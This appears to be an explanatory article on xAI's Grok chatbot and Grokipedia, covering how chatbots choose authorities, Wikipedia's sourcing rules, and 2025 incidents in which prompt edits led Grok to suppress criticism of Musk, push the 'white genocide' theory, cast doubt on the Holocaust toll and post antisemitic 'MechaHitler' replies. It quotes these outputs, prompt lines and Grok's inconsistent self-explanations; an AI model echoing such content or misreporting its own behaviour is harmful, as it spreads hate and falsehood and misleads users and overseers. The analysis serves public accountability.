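# Grok and Grokipedia: xAI's rejection of mainstream media and Wikipedia as authorities

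## How a chatbot decides whom to believe, and why xAI objected

Grok is the name of both a chatbot and the family of language models it runs on. They come from xAI, a company Elon Musk founded in 2023. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it. The chatbot has its own app and website, and its account on Musk's social network X, @grok, replies publicly to users who tag it. In 2025, xAI instructed Grok to distrust established news media. On 27 October 2025, it launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes and that Musk intends as a replacement for Wikipedia.

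Both moves concern reference authorities, meaning the newspapers, courts, scholarly bodies and encyclopedias whose judgement people use to decide what counts as established. Few people can check for themselves how many died in a war or whether a vaccine works, so they rely on an institution that has checked. A chatbot relies on such institutions too, though less visibly. Musk complained that Grok had come to rely on institutions that did not deserve to be trusted.

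### One question and several ways to change the answer

In June 2025 a user on X asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more politically violent since 2016. The reply, which The New World quotes, began "Since 2016, data suggests right-wing political violence has been more frequent and deadly". It cited the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and the El Paso shooting of 2019 as examples and added a caveat about possible media bias.

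The question is factual, but answering it requires someone to decide which attacks count as political, which side each attacker belongs to, and whether to count incidents or deaths. Any answer therefore relies on someone's count, and a developer can influence at several points which count the chatbot uses.

The earliest influence on whom a chatbot believes is its training text. Developers build a language model by having it predict the next word across a vast amount of writing. Yasseri (2025), in *Grokipedia*, an essay from the fortnight before the encyclopedia's launch, lists social media, books, news articles and Wikipedia among the material. The model isn't given a list of trusted newspapers. If official reports, press stories and encyclopedia articles keep repeating one finding about political violence, the model learns that it is a likely continuation and will tend to produce it, whether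 or not it can name a source. Yasseri warns that models favour majority views for this reason, and that their confident prose creates an "illusion of consensus". Different training text would make different claims likely. Grok's included posts from X, according to Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, whom Czopek (2025) interviewed in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* for PolitiFact, a fact-checking site that Poynter owns.

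The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Often, people or another model score rival answers, and the training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose there are two draft answers on political violence, one with figures from the Department of Homeland Security and one that treats the matter as too contested to settle. If the scorers keep preferring official figures, Grok will quote them more often, including on questions that no scorer ever saw. A developer can also use fine-tuning to change answers on particular subjects. In the CNN report *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot*, Gold quotes Dan Neely, who runs a company that protects celebrities from deepfakes, as saying that xAI could adjust weights and data labels just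 in the areas where it saw problems.

The system prompt, by contrast, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It is a set of plain-language instructions that the developer places before every conversation and that users normally don't see. If xAI added one line telling Grok to treat press reports as biased, the model might drop a newspaper's tally and keep the government's, open with a warning, or call the question unresolved. The effect is hard to predict because the line applies to every question, and its author can have tested only a few. "A single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people," Mahadevan told Czopek. An employee can write that sentence in a minute, which makes the method attractive but also accounts for much of its danger.

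Grok can also search the web or X while it answers, which is called retrieval. The software gives the model the search results along with the user's question. This lets a chatbot discuss events more recent than its training text. For the violence question, a web search might bring up a government report and several news stories, while a search of X might bring up people arguing about them. Training, fine-tuning and the system prompt still determine how the model interprets the results.

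An outsider can rarely tell from a single answer which of these produced it. The caveat about media bias in Grok's reply could have come from arguments in the training text, from scorers who liked hedged answers, from a line in the prompt, or from a post the search turned up. Only someone who could remove one component at a time and ask the question again could be certain. The same problem arises in almost every later dispute over why Grok wrote what it did.

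### How Wikipedia settles a dispute

Since 2001, Wikipedia has faced a similar problem with its volunteer editors, who often disagree and mostly can't prove their expertise to one another. Its solution was a verifiability policy, which as of April 2024 required articles to be based on previously published information rather than on editors' beliefs or experiences. Even an editor who is certain of a fact can't add it until a reliable source has published it. An older version of the policy included the phrase "verifiability, not truth".

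Whoever adds or restores a statement on Wikipedia must cite a source that directly supports it. A reliable source is an independent publication with a reputation for checking facts. Peer-reviewed work usually ranks highest in history, medicine and science, and editors may also use textbooks, books from respected publishers, mainstream magazines and reputable newspapers. Self-published material, including social media posts, is largely excluded, as is Wikipedia itself, because an error could otherwise be cited as evidence for itself.

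The policy also prefers secondary sources, which analyse or report on evidence, to primary ones, which are the evidence itself. On the political violence question, for example, an editor must report the conclusions of a scholar or newspaper that has analysed the attacks. If the editor instead took several databases of attacks, sorted the attackers by ideology and added up the dead, readers would have to trust an anonymous volunteer's sorting, so Wikipedia forbids this as original research.

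When reliable sources disagree, Wikipedia's neutral point of view rule requires an article to present the significant views fairly and in proportion to their support in reliable sources, not among editors or the general public. The sources themselves need not be neutral, and a newspaper with a clear political leaning can still be a reliable source for facts it has checked. Claims that contradict the prevailing view among experts need several high-quality sources, and Wikipedia advises particular caution when proponents allege a conspiracy to silence them.

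If Wikipedia's reliable sources are all wrong, the article will be wrong too, and an editor who knows better can't correct it until one of those sources changes its account. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, accepted this in 2003, when he wrote that a view held by an extremely small minority does not belong in the encyclopedia whether or not it is true.

Editors still have to agree on which outlets are reliable, and since 2018 they have summarized their recurring arguments in Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. The ratings run from "generally reliable" through a middle category for outlets on which editors reached no clear consensus, then "generally unreliable" and "deprecated", to "blacklisted", where the software will not save a link. A rating is a starting point, because a poor outlet may still be usable for routine facts about itself, and a good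 newspaper may be a bad source on a highly technical subject.

Critics nonetheless see the list as a ban on certain opinions. White, a partisan of Wikipedia who has edited it for more than eighteen years, disputes this in *Elon Musk and the right's war on Wikipedia*. She argues that editors deprecated the *Daily Mail* in 2017 because it had fabricated quotations and left false stories uncorrected, while they rate *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Telegraph*, which also lean right, as generally reliable. She concedes that more far-right than left-wing outlets are at the unreliable end of the list, but attributes this to how often the far-right outlets publish falsehoods. Larry Sanger, who helped found Wikipedia and left about a year later, thinks the reason is the raters' own politics.

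### Musk's turn against Wikipedia

Musk used to admire Wikipedia. In the posts that White collects, he wrote in March 2017 that he loved it, and in January 2021 he wished it a happy birthday. But in July 2022 a false story spread that Wikipedia had redefined "recession" to help the Biden administration, and Musk told Wales that the site was "losing its objectivity". That December he accused it of "a non-trivial left-wing bias" and called it "overly controlled by mainstream media".

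In October 2023, Elon Musk offered Wikipedia a billion dollars to rename itself "Dickipedia", according to The Living Library. On 24 December 2024, he urged people to "stop donating to Wokepedia until they restore balance to their editing authority".

White thinks the principle grew out of a personal grievance, because Musk's earliest complaints were about his own biography, which described him as an early investor in Tesla rather than a founder. The dates only partly support her, because he made that complaint in December 2019, more than a year before the birthday greeting. Even proof of a personal motive would not settle whether the general charge is correct.

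Musk made the charge most clearly in January 2025, after his Wikipedia page described a gesture he had made at Donald Trump's inauguration events, which many observers took for a Nazi salute. *The Right Takes Aim at Wikipedia* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, quotes him as saying that because Wikipedia treats "legacy media propaganda" as a "valid" source, it "naturally simply becomes an extension of" that propaganda. By "legacy media" he means long-established news organisations. He also called on his supporters to "defund" the site. According to SpaceDaily, Wales asked him what in the description was inaccurate and suggested that Musk was unhappy because Wikipedia was not for sale.

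This argument is stronger than one might expect from the jokes about Wikipedia's name, because it does not assume that editors act in bad faith. If the press leans one way, articles will lean the same way even when editors follow the rules perfectly. Yasseri, who does not side with Musk on this subject, agrees that Wikipedia's ban on original research makes it reflect the biases of the media and academia it draws on.

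By June 2025 Musk was making the same charge against his own chatbot. "Major fail, as this is objectively false. Grok is parroting legacy media," he wrote under the answer about political violence, adding that he was "working on it". He gave no competing count. The answer was a poor example of parroting legacy media, since Gold reports that Grok had cited government sources, including the Department of Homeland Security. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) adds that the answer holds for the years back to at least 2001.

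Some of Musk's other objections to Grok's sources are broader than others. Fortune (2025) mentions complaints about its use of *Rolling Stone* and Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog. Wikipedia's editors also had reservations about these two, and White notes that the perennial sources list labels both as partisan. But Harrison Dupré, in *Why Elon Musk Is Furious*, describes Musk's anger at Grok for naming *The Atlantic* and the BBC as credible, and a standard that excludes the BBC would leave few large news organisations acceptable. Musk was also suspicious of Community Notes, X's own fact-checking feature, in which users write and rate corrections to posts. In a post that Mediaite quotes, he wrote that it was "increasingly being gamed by governments & legacy media". Yasseri and his colleagues found that Community Notes contributors cite Wikipedia more than any other source except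 X itself.

### The plan to rewrite human knowledge

Within days of the exchange about political violence, Musk proposed a much larger change than a new line in a prompt. In a post of 21 June 2025, which LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that xAI would use Grok 3.5, then in development, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then "retrain on that". His reason was that any foundation model, the large general-purpose kind that chatbots run on, had "far too much garbage" in it if it was "trained on uncorrected data".

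Under the plan, an existing model corrects the text that humans have written, and xAI then trains a new model on the corrected version instead of the original. Musk described the correcting step in more detail that September. According to Paoli (2025), in *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source*, Grok would take a source such as a Wikipedia page, identify what was true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrite the page accordingly. Grokipedia, which grew out of that idea, launched a month later.

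Some of this is plausible. Human writing is full of contradictions, and a model that reasons well can catch an arithmetic error or a news story that misreports the document it cites. But reasoning from first principles cannot establish who carried out an attack or what he believed. The model needs testimony or records for that, and it must already have some way to choose between them when they conflict. The model making the corrections was also trained on the uncorrected text that Musk called garbage.

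Musk looked to X users for part of the missing standard. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* reports that he asked them to post "divisive facts" for use in training Grok, meaning statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Czopek found replies claiming that second-hand smoke is not real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is unknown whether any of these claims were used to train Grok. The replies show that a request for suppressed truths also attracts falsehoods, so somebody would still have to check them.

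Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told Gold that retraining a model to remove what Musk disliked would make it "almost certainly worse". Cohere competes with xAI, so his view warrants some caution. Gold also cites an unnamed source who said that Musk's advisers had told him Grok "can't just be molded" to his point of view, and that he understood this. It is unclear how much of the plan xAI carried out that summer. Grok 4 appeared on 9 July, eighteen days after the post, which seems far too soon for xAI to have finished a rewrite on that scale and fully trained a model on the result.

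### What would replace the authorities

Musk's complaints about Wikipedia and Grok make most sense as a single causal argument that the press is biased, Wikipedia's rules pass that bias on, developers train models on both, and the models end up biased in the same direction. The evidence about bias in the press and Wikipedia is contested. The middle steps are broadly right, since Wikipedia does follow its sources and models do learn from both Wikipedia and the press.

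The last step of Musk's argument is weaker than he makes it sound. Training text also includes books and a great deal of social media, and the developer then shapes the model's answers through fine-tuning and the system prompt. A slant in Grok's answers could therefore come from xAI as well as from a newsroom. The argument also conflates bias with error, which Wikipedia's policy treats separately. A newspaper may let its politics influence which stories it covers and still report a death toll correctly, so a model that learns to discount the newspaper may discard accurate facts along with the slant.

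xAI could try to break the chain in more than one place. It could edit the system prompt, which is quick, or alter the training text, which is slow and expensive, or publish an encyclopedia of its own. None of these, however, does away with the need for an authority. Told to disregard the press, Grok would still have to answer the user who asked about political violence, and something would have to settle the answer: official statistics, perhaps, or whatever posts a search of X brought up, or the model's own guess at what sounds right, or the opinions of the man who owns the company. From February 2025 onwards xAI's changes to Grok put that to the test: once a system is told to discount the established authorities, what takes their place?

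## February to May 2025: the first instructions about which sources to ignore

Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, X users asked it "Who is the biggest misinformation spreader?" with its "Think" setting on. This setting displays the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* reported that the chain of thought referred to an explicit instruction not to mention Donald Trump or Elon Musk. TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour once. The user Wyatt Walls posted the wording, which MacRumors (2025) reprinted: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

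Walls found the line in the part of the system prompt that handles search results. Grok could still find articles critical of Musk, but it had to set them aside before answering. The rule sorted sources by their conclusions, so it excluded both a careful count of false posts and an anonymous insult if they accused Musk, and it kept any article that defended him, whoever wrote it. Wikipedia, by contrast, rates publications on their record, not on whom they criticise.

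Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the instruction and blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that this person came from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk "was not involved at any point". xAI removed the line once users pointed it out. *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (The Decoder, 2025) adds that xAI reportedly missed the change in review before a larger update, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with the claim that the employee consulted nobody. Babuschkin thought the system was "working as it should" because the prompts were open to users. But xAI was not yet publishing them, and this one included an order never to display it. He described that order as a precaution against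 the prompt appearing in answers by accident.

MacRumors found Grok 3 naming Musk and Trump again within days of the repair, but by 13 April it had stopped. The Decoder asked both Grok 2 and Grok 3, rephrased the question and followed up, and each time was told that the largest source was hard to identify. That answer is defensible on its own, since "biggest" could mean the most posts, views or harm. xAI said it had not changed the prompt, so The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other adjustment behind the scenes. That is plausible, but it relies on xAI's word about the prompt. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for more openness about such methods.

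### The "white genocide" replies

On Wednesday 14 May, the @grok account began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. The phrase refers to a far-right conspiracy theory that white South Africans, especially farmers, are the victims of an organised campaign of killing. Grok raised the subject in reply to a picture of a dog and a question about how often HBO had changed its name. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that it did the same when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics. Sometimes Grok apologised for going off topic and then immediately brought up South Africa again.

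The theory was in the news. Days earlier the Trump administration had resettled a group of white Afrikaners in the United States, and Musk had promoted similar claims, as VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* notes. Czopek found no evidence that South Africa had sponsored or organised killings of white farmers.

Grok presented the theory as disputed rather than simply endorsing it. When a user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate, Grok replied, in an answer Czopek quotes, that the theory was "highly debated". It cited AfriForum, an Afrikaner lobby group, on murder rates and racial motives, and then reported that South African courts and officials had called the narrative "imagined", including in a 2025 ruling. Because the answer treated the lobby group and the courts as two sides of a debate, a reader who knew nothing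 of the subject would have thought the question was open.

xAI's explanation came late on Thursday, nearly two days after the event by Cheddar's reckoning. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, the company wrote, someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the @grok account's prompt. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated xAI's "internal policies and core values". By then the off-topic replies had largely stopped, and many had disappeared from X. xAI restored the earlier prompt, but it did not name the person responsible or publish the altered text.

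Other evidence makes a prompt change the likely cause. The behaviour started and stopped abruptly, which fits an edit to a prompt better than a slow drift in the model. Independent researchers also got similar answers by putting a short text in front of ordinary questions. *Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*, in The Conversation, recounts that the text told the model to "always regard the claims of 'white genocide' in South Africa as true" and to cite the anti-apartheid chant "Kill the Boer". A couple of sentences are therefore enough to produce such replies, though the test can't show that xAI's employee used those sentences. An instruction with "always" in it may also affect every conversation, which could explain why baseball fans heard about South Africa.

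Whether the edit was "unauthorized" is harder to check, because only xAI knows who had permission. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit got around the company's review process. If so, three months after the February episode, one person could still change what Grok told everyone who tagged it.

### From scepticism to denial

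On 15 May, a day after the South Africa replies began, a user asked Grok, "How many Jews did Hitler kill?" Grok answered that historical records, "often cited by mainstream sources", put the number at around six million. It then said it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence", because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also called the scale of the tragedy "undeniable". The text of the reply in Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) also includes a condemnation of the genocide.

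There is extensive primary evidence for the Holocaust death toll. The Guardian points out that Grok overlooked reports and records from Nazi Germany. One is a January 1943 telegram, intercepted by British codebreakers, in which an SS officer counted 1,274,166 arrivals at four camps in occupied Poland by the end of 1942. Demographers compare pre-war censuses with the number of survivors and allow for emigration. In 1946 the judges at Nuremberg cited an estimate of six million by Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportations. Historians' totals range from a little over five million to around six million because the records are incomplete, but these separate methods, none of which depends on newspapers, give totals of the same order of magnitude.

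The prompt that xAI published after these events suggests how a rule about the media could lead a model to an answer like this. TechYes quotes its instructions for the @grok account: "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." Grok was to stick only to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality" and to remember that the search results it received "are NOT your beliefs".

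Read charitably, the prompt gives sound advice against blind deference, but it includes no test for telling blind deference from the reasonable kind. Six million is the figure in the history books, so Grok can label it "mainstream". Because the rule discourages relying on mainstream authority, Grok requires primary evidence instead. It then uses the absence of that evidence from its own short reply as a reason for doubt, and suggests a motive for fabrication. Any published number could have been manipulated, so that possibility is no evidence against this one.

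Part of the trouble is that "mainstream" covers both a columnist's opinion and a total that historians have compiled from archives. Almost every well-established fact is mainstream, because it became established when the relevant institutions examined and accepted it. A rule of general scepticism therefore applies to the best-supported facts as much as to the weakest press story, unless the instructions also require the model to check how an authority knows what it claims. "Truth-seeking" and "neutrality" can't solve this problem, because neither term contains any information about what happened in Poland in 1942.

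*Musk's AI bot Grok blames its Holocaust scepticism on programming error* (2025) reports that since 2013 the US State Department has counted minimising the number of victims, in contradiction to reliable sources, as Holocaust denial or distortion. Grok did not deny the genocide or offer a lower number. But suggesting without evidence that someone may have inflated the total is a standard tactic in denialist writing, and it encourages readers to assume a lower number. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, called the answer "a blatant instance of Holocaust denial".

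### Did the unauthorised change cause it?

That Friday, a user asked Grok why it had doubted the Holocaust figure. Grok's reply attributed this to "an unauthorized change to my programming on May 14, 2025", which it said had made it "question mainstream narratives". Many reports repeated this as the explanation. The senator's letter attributes this explanation to xAI, but the company's published statement mentions only "a specific response on a political topic". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI did not clarify whether the Holocaust answer was related to the South Africa change.

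Grok's explanations of its own behavior are unreliable. A language model can't look up who edited its prompt last Wednesday unless somebody gives it that information, and by Friday xAI's statement was circulating on X, where Grok could find and repeat it. Its accounts also conflict. In one reply that Futurism quotes, Grok claimed that its answer had been "nuanced, not skeptical", although it had used the word "skeptical" itself. In another, it called the episode a "programming error" and added that there was "academic debate on exact figures", which again made an ordinary margin of error sound like a controversy.

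According to Grok, xAI had corrected the change by 15 May, the same day Grok gave the answer, so the question may have come shortly before or after the correction. A bigger difficulty is that an order about South Africa doesn't explain why Grok's answer questioned a death toll in Europe. A broader order to question mainstream narratives would explain both episodes, and The Decoder considers this possible, but the evidence that such an order existed comes from Grok's own description of its temporary prompt.

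The approved prompt may also have caused the answer, since it too told Grok to be extremely sceptical of mainstream authority. If that sentence was in force on 15 May, it could explain the answer without a rogue employee. It is unclear whether it was. xAI said it had restored the previous version of the prompt, which suggests that the sentence was older than the incident. However, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes it as part of an update about two months before July. The sentence also cannot have produced denial every time. The Decoder found that by 21 May Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources, and there is no report that xAI had removed the sentence by then.

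An ablation, which removes one component at a time, could separate these explanations. xAI would ask the same model the question several hundred times under the altered prompt, the restored prompt, and the restored prompt without its sentence on mainstream authority, and count the answers that cast doubt on the figure. Outsiders can't run the full comparison without the altered prompt. xAI's account of the South Africa replies is broadly credible, but the evidence that it also explains the Holocaust answer comes mainly from Grok's own output.

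### What xAI published, and what stayed hidden

Along with its explanation, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok", according to IT-Online. It also promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers. The repository covers the chat assistant and the @grok account. Of the major AI companies in TechYes's comparison, only xAI and Anthropic had made their system prompts public.

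After xAI published its prompts, *The New York Times* ran versions from different dates through Grok's programming interface and put the same 41 political questions to each. This shows how much a prompt's wording matters when the rest stays the same. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that, under the prompt of 16 May, Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics". This resembles the Holocaust answer, because government statistics on the subject exist and Grok dismissed or overlooked them. Yet the live @grok account cited such statistics when a user asked it much the same question in June. Re-running an old prompt evidently doesn't recreate everything that shaped an answer on the day, such as search results.

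Outsiders also can't be sure that the published prompt is the one in use. After the antisemitic posts of July 2025, xAI blamed a passage in its instructions that the programmer Simon Willison could not find in the repository's history. He concluded that xAI was updating the repository by hand and that this was "clearly not adequate for the job". 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes how Grok's website accidentally exposed the prompts for several characters, including one instructed to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world.

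Even a complete and current repository would show only the system prompt. If xAI was right that the prompt had stayed the same, the repository could not have explained why Grok stopped naming Musk in April. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* describes internal documents in which xAI told its "tutors", who label and assess training material during fine-tuning, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Their judgements can alter Grok's answers on any subject without any change to the prompts on GitHub.

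## July 2025: new instructions and the antisemitic posts

On 4 July 2025, a little over two weeks after accusing Grok of "parroting legacy media", Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users "should notice a difference". He didn't say whether the company had retrained the model, edited its prompt or changed how it searched. Four days later, the @grok account published posts praising Adolf Hitler.

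### From the announcement to the shutdown

Grok soon began giving odd replies. According to the Daily Dot, users later collected some that dated back to 5 July. In one early exchange, a user asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing. Grok said it would be "detrimental" and, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The AI commentator Zvi prints the rest of the thread in *No, Grok, No*. Grok went on to say that electing more Republicans "isn't inherently bad", again citing Heritage, but added a reservation from the Brookings Institution. One user concluded that xAI had changed the code, but another pointed out that the published prompts were still the same.

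A second thread began with a viral remark that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know". Users asked Grok what there was to know, and then whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood. Grok named "Jewish executives" and wrote that critics blamed them for subversive themes. Its reply did not identify this as an old antisemitic accusation.

On Sunday 6 July xAI added two lines to the prompt it publishes for Grok, instructing it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided those claims were well substantiated. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI non-profit CivAI, dated the change to Monday when he spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and called the new version more aggressive than earlier ones. According to a post that Zvi quotes, Wyatt Walls, the user who had posted the February instruction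 about Musk and Trump, noticed that at about the same time xAI had also removed lines instructing Grok to be cautious about X posts and web search results.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated some of the software that assembles the @grok account's instructions. The worst posts followed on Tuesday. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had described children killed by a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas as "future fascists". Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism, and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. When someone asked why, it approved of measures that included camps. It also embraced "MechaHitler", the name of a robot Hitler in the video game Wolfenstein 3D.

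xAI noticed the replies on Tuesday morning but left the account running until about 3:13 p.m. Pacific, according to the company's full statement, which the Dutch-language page *groks instructies* reproduces. For a while afterwards Grok could answer only with pictures. At about 7 p.m. Eastern, less than an hour after the shutdown, the account announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests a filter on finished replies. Late that evening the company also took out the line about politically incorrect claims, as *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* reports.

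Turkey banned the chatbot because it had insulted the country's president. Grok had also directed obscene abuse at the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, according to The Listener, a New Zealand magazine. In the United States, a task force on antisemitism sent xAI a letter, which also described Grok's May answer about the Holocaust as denial. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, resigned on 9 July, a day after the posts. Many people connected her departure with them because of the timing, but her announcement didn't mention Grok and she had reportedly been preparing to leave for months.

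### xAI's explanation

xAI published an apology and a technical account in the night of 11 to 12 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes both at length. The company blamed Monday night's software update, which had "unexpectedly" added a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that xAI no longer intended to use, to what the @grok account received with each post. They remained active for 16 hours. xAI then ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments" to find out which of the old lines had done the damage, and named three.

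Two sets of instructions therefore applied on 8 July, and some of their wording is similar enough to confuse readers. The table lists the lines relevant to the dispute.

| Instruction | Where it came from | Did xAI blame it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased | Published prompt, 6 July | No |
| Do not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated | Published prompt, 6 July | No |
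| "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" | Old instructions, restored on 7 July; also in the prompt published in May | No |
| Tell it like it is and do not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" | Old instructions, restored on 7 July | Yes |
| Understand the tone, context and language of the post and reflect them | Old instructions, restored on 7 July | Yes |
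| Reply "just like a human" and keep it engaging | Old instructions, restored on 7 July | Yes |

On Tuesday night xAI removed a published line about political correctness that asked for evidence. At the weekend it blamed an older line on the same subject, about offending people, which did not ask for evidence. The three lines xAI blamed did not include either of the two instructions to distrust the media. Willison could not find the older line about offending people in xAI's repository. Gruber (2025), a technology blogger, observes that publishing prompt changes had been the company's main argument for trusting it after the South Africa episode in May.

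xAI and Musk had offered other explanations earlier in the week. On Tuesday evening the @grok account called the posts an error "from an earlier model iteration", which puts the fault in the model. On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please", which puts much of it on the users. The weekend statement blamed a software update and called it "independent of the underlying language model". Yet on 12 July, in a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), Musk complained that he had spent hours on the system prompt without success because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

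These accounts are partly compatible, because a bad prompt can bring out a tendency that a model already has, which hostile users can then exploit. But if the model mattered as much as Musk implied in his post, the statement left out a major cause.

The statement also can't explain everything that users saw. The strange replies began on Saturday, but the old instructions didn't take effect until Monday night. The answers about Democrats and Jewish executives were milder than the praise of Hitler, and the 16 hours xAI gave may well cover all the worst posts. But something had altered Grok's answers before the faulty update, and xAI has not identified it.

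### How much the ablations can establish

For this question, an ablation is much better evidence than the order of events. If hateful replies to threads like those of 8 July became rarer when xAI removed a particular line, that line was contributing to them. The company also says that after deleting the old instructions, it simulated the original threads and confirmed that the problem was gone.

But xAI reported only its conclusions. It did not publish the number of threads or runs, the rate of hateful replies under each version, or any results for the lines it ruled out as causes, and it did not explain how it decided that a reply was bad. The company also had an interest in the outcome, because blaming obsolete code was less embarrassing than blaming a policy that its owner had been demanding in public for weeks.

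Even if xAI had been entirely candid, removing one line at a time can miss a cause when two lines have the same effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that the full set of instructions produces 40 hateful replies in 100 attempts. Removing the line about tone reduces the number to 5, so that line clearly matters. Removing the line about not deferring to the media reduces it only to 38, so that line seems to matter little. But the old instructions also told Grok that it was "maximally based", internet slang for someone who says unpopular things without caring who objects. If either this line or the media line is enough on its own to make Grok dismissive of conventional opinion, the effect would become clear only when both were removed. xAI's "ablations and experiments" may have included tests of that kind, but its statement describes none.

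The ablations also tested only one version of Grok, so they can show which lines made it produce such posts, but not why it was so susceptible to them. Zvi was "very confident" that adding the published line on political incorrectness to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. He hadn't tested this, and he was writing before xAI disclosed the other old instructions. Separating the prompt's effect from the model's would require the kind of comparison he suggests, with several models given the same lines and the same threads.

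Outsiders can now attempt part of this because the statement lists the old instructions. To do the rest, they would need the threads, some of which X deleted, the rest of the prompt, and the version of Grok 3 running that day, which xAI has since withdrawn. *The New York Times* later reran several of Grok's old prompts with political survey questions. Those questions test Grok's opinions, so the results neither confirm nor contradict what xAI found about the threads.

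### Imitation of the thread

Two of the three lines that xAI blamed describe how Grok should reply and have no political content. Their effect depends on the thread, because when a user tags @grok, the model receives the post and the surrounding conversation along with its instructions. If people in the thread are trading antisemitic jokes, an instruction to reflect their tone calls for another antisemitic joke. xAI concluded that the lines had led Grok to follow earlier posts in the thread instead of answering responsibly or refusing.

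The process can reinforce itself because a language model continues text that includes its own earlier replies. Once Grok had made one remark about Jewish surnames, its most likely next reply was what someone who made such a remark would write next. Users who wanted a more extreme post could get one by continuing to ask. Zvi described this mechanism on 9 July, several days before xAI published its findings.

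"MechaHitler" seems to have started, roughly, when users offered Grok a choice between that name and an offensive nickname for a Jewish character. One commentator whom Zvi quotes thought it unfair to say Grok had proclaimed itself MechaHitler. Zvi agrees that this is a stretch, but only a bit of one, because Grok could easily have picked the other name and instead enthusiastically took on the role.

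The contrast between the @grok account and Grok's private chat window is better evidence. On 9 July Zvi wrote that, by all reports so far, only the account had gone wrong. xAI also stated that no other service using its models was affected. If both ran on the same model, the difference must have come from their instructions, the surrounding posts, or both. The edit that Walls noticed fits this explanation, because a model no longer told to treat X posts with caution is more likely to be influenced by them.

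Grok 4, which xAI launched on 9 July, later showed a similar weakness even without an instruction to match anyone's tone. When users asked for its surname, it had no answer and searched the web, where it found the viral posts in which Grok had called itself MechaHitler. It sometimes treated these jokes about itself as a source and gave MechaHitler as its name. xAI acknowledged the problem on 15 July in a statement that Willison quotes.

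Imitation doesn't explain every post. Engadget notes that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. The Steinberg account's post was cruel, but the part that reporters quoted contains nothing about Jews, and the remark about surnames came from Grok. Another of the old instructions may have contributed. It required Grok to mention any news, backstory or world event related to a post, and a model could treat an antisemitic meme as relevant backstory. This is a guess, and xAI's statement doesn't list that instruction among the causes.

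Zvi warns that users can hide invisible instructions in a message to Grok, so Grok may have been following such instructions when it wrote some of the posts that look unprompted in screenshots. Only xAI has the full input for each reply, so nobody else can say how many posts this applies to.

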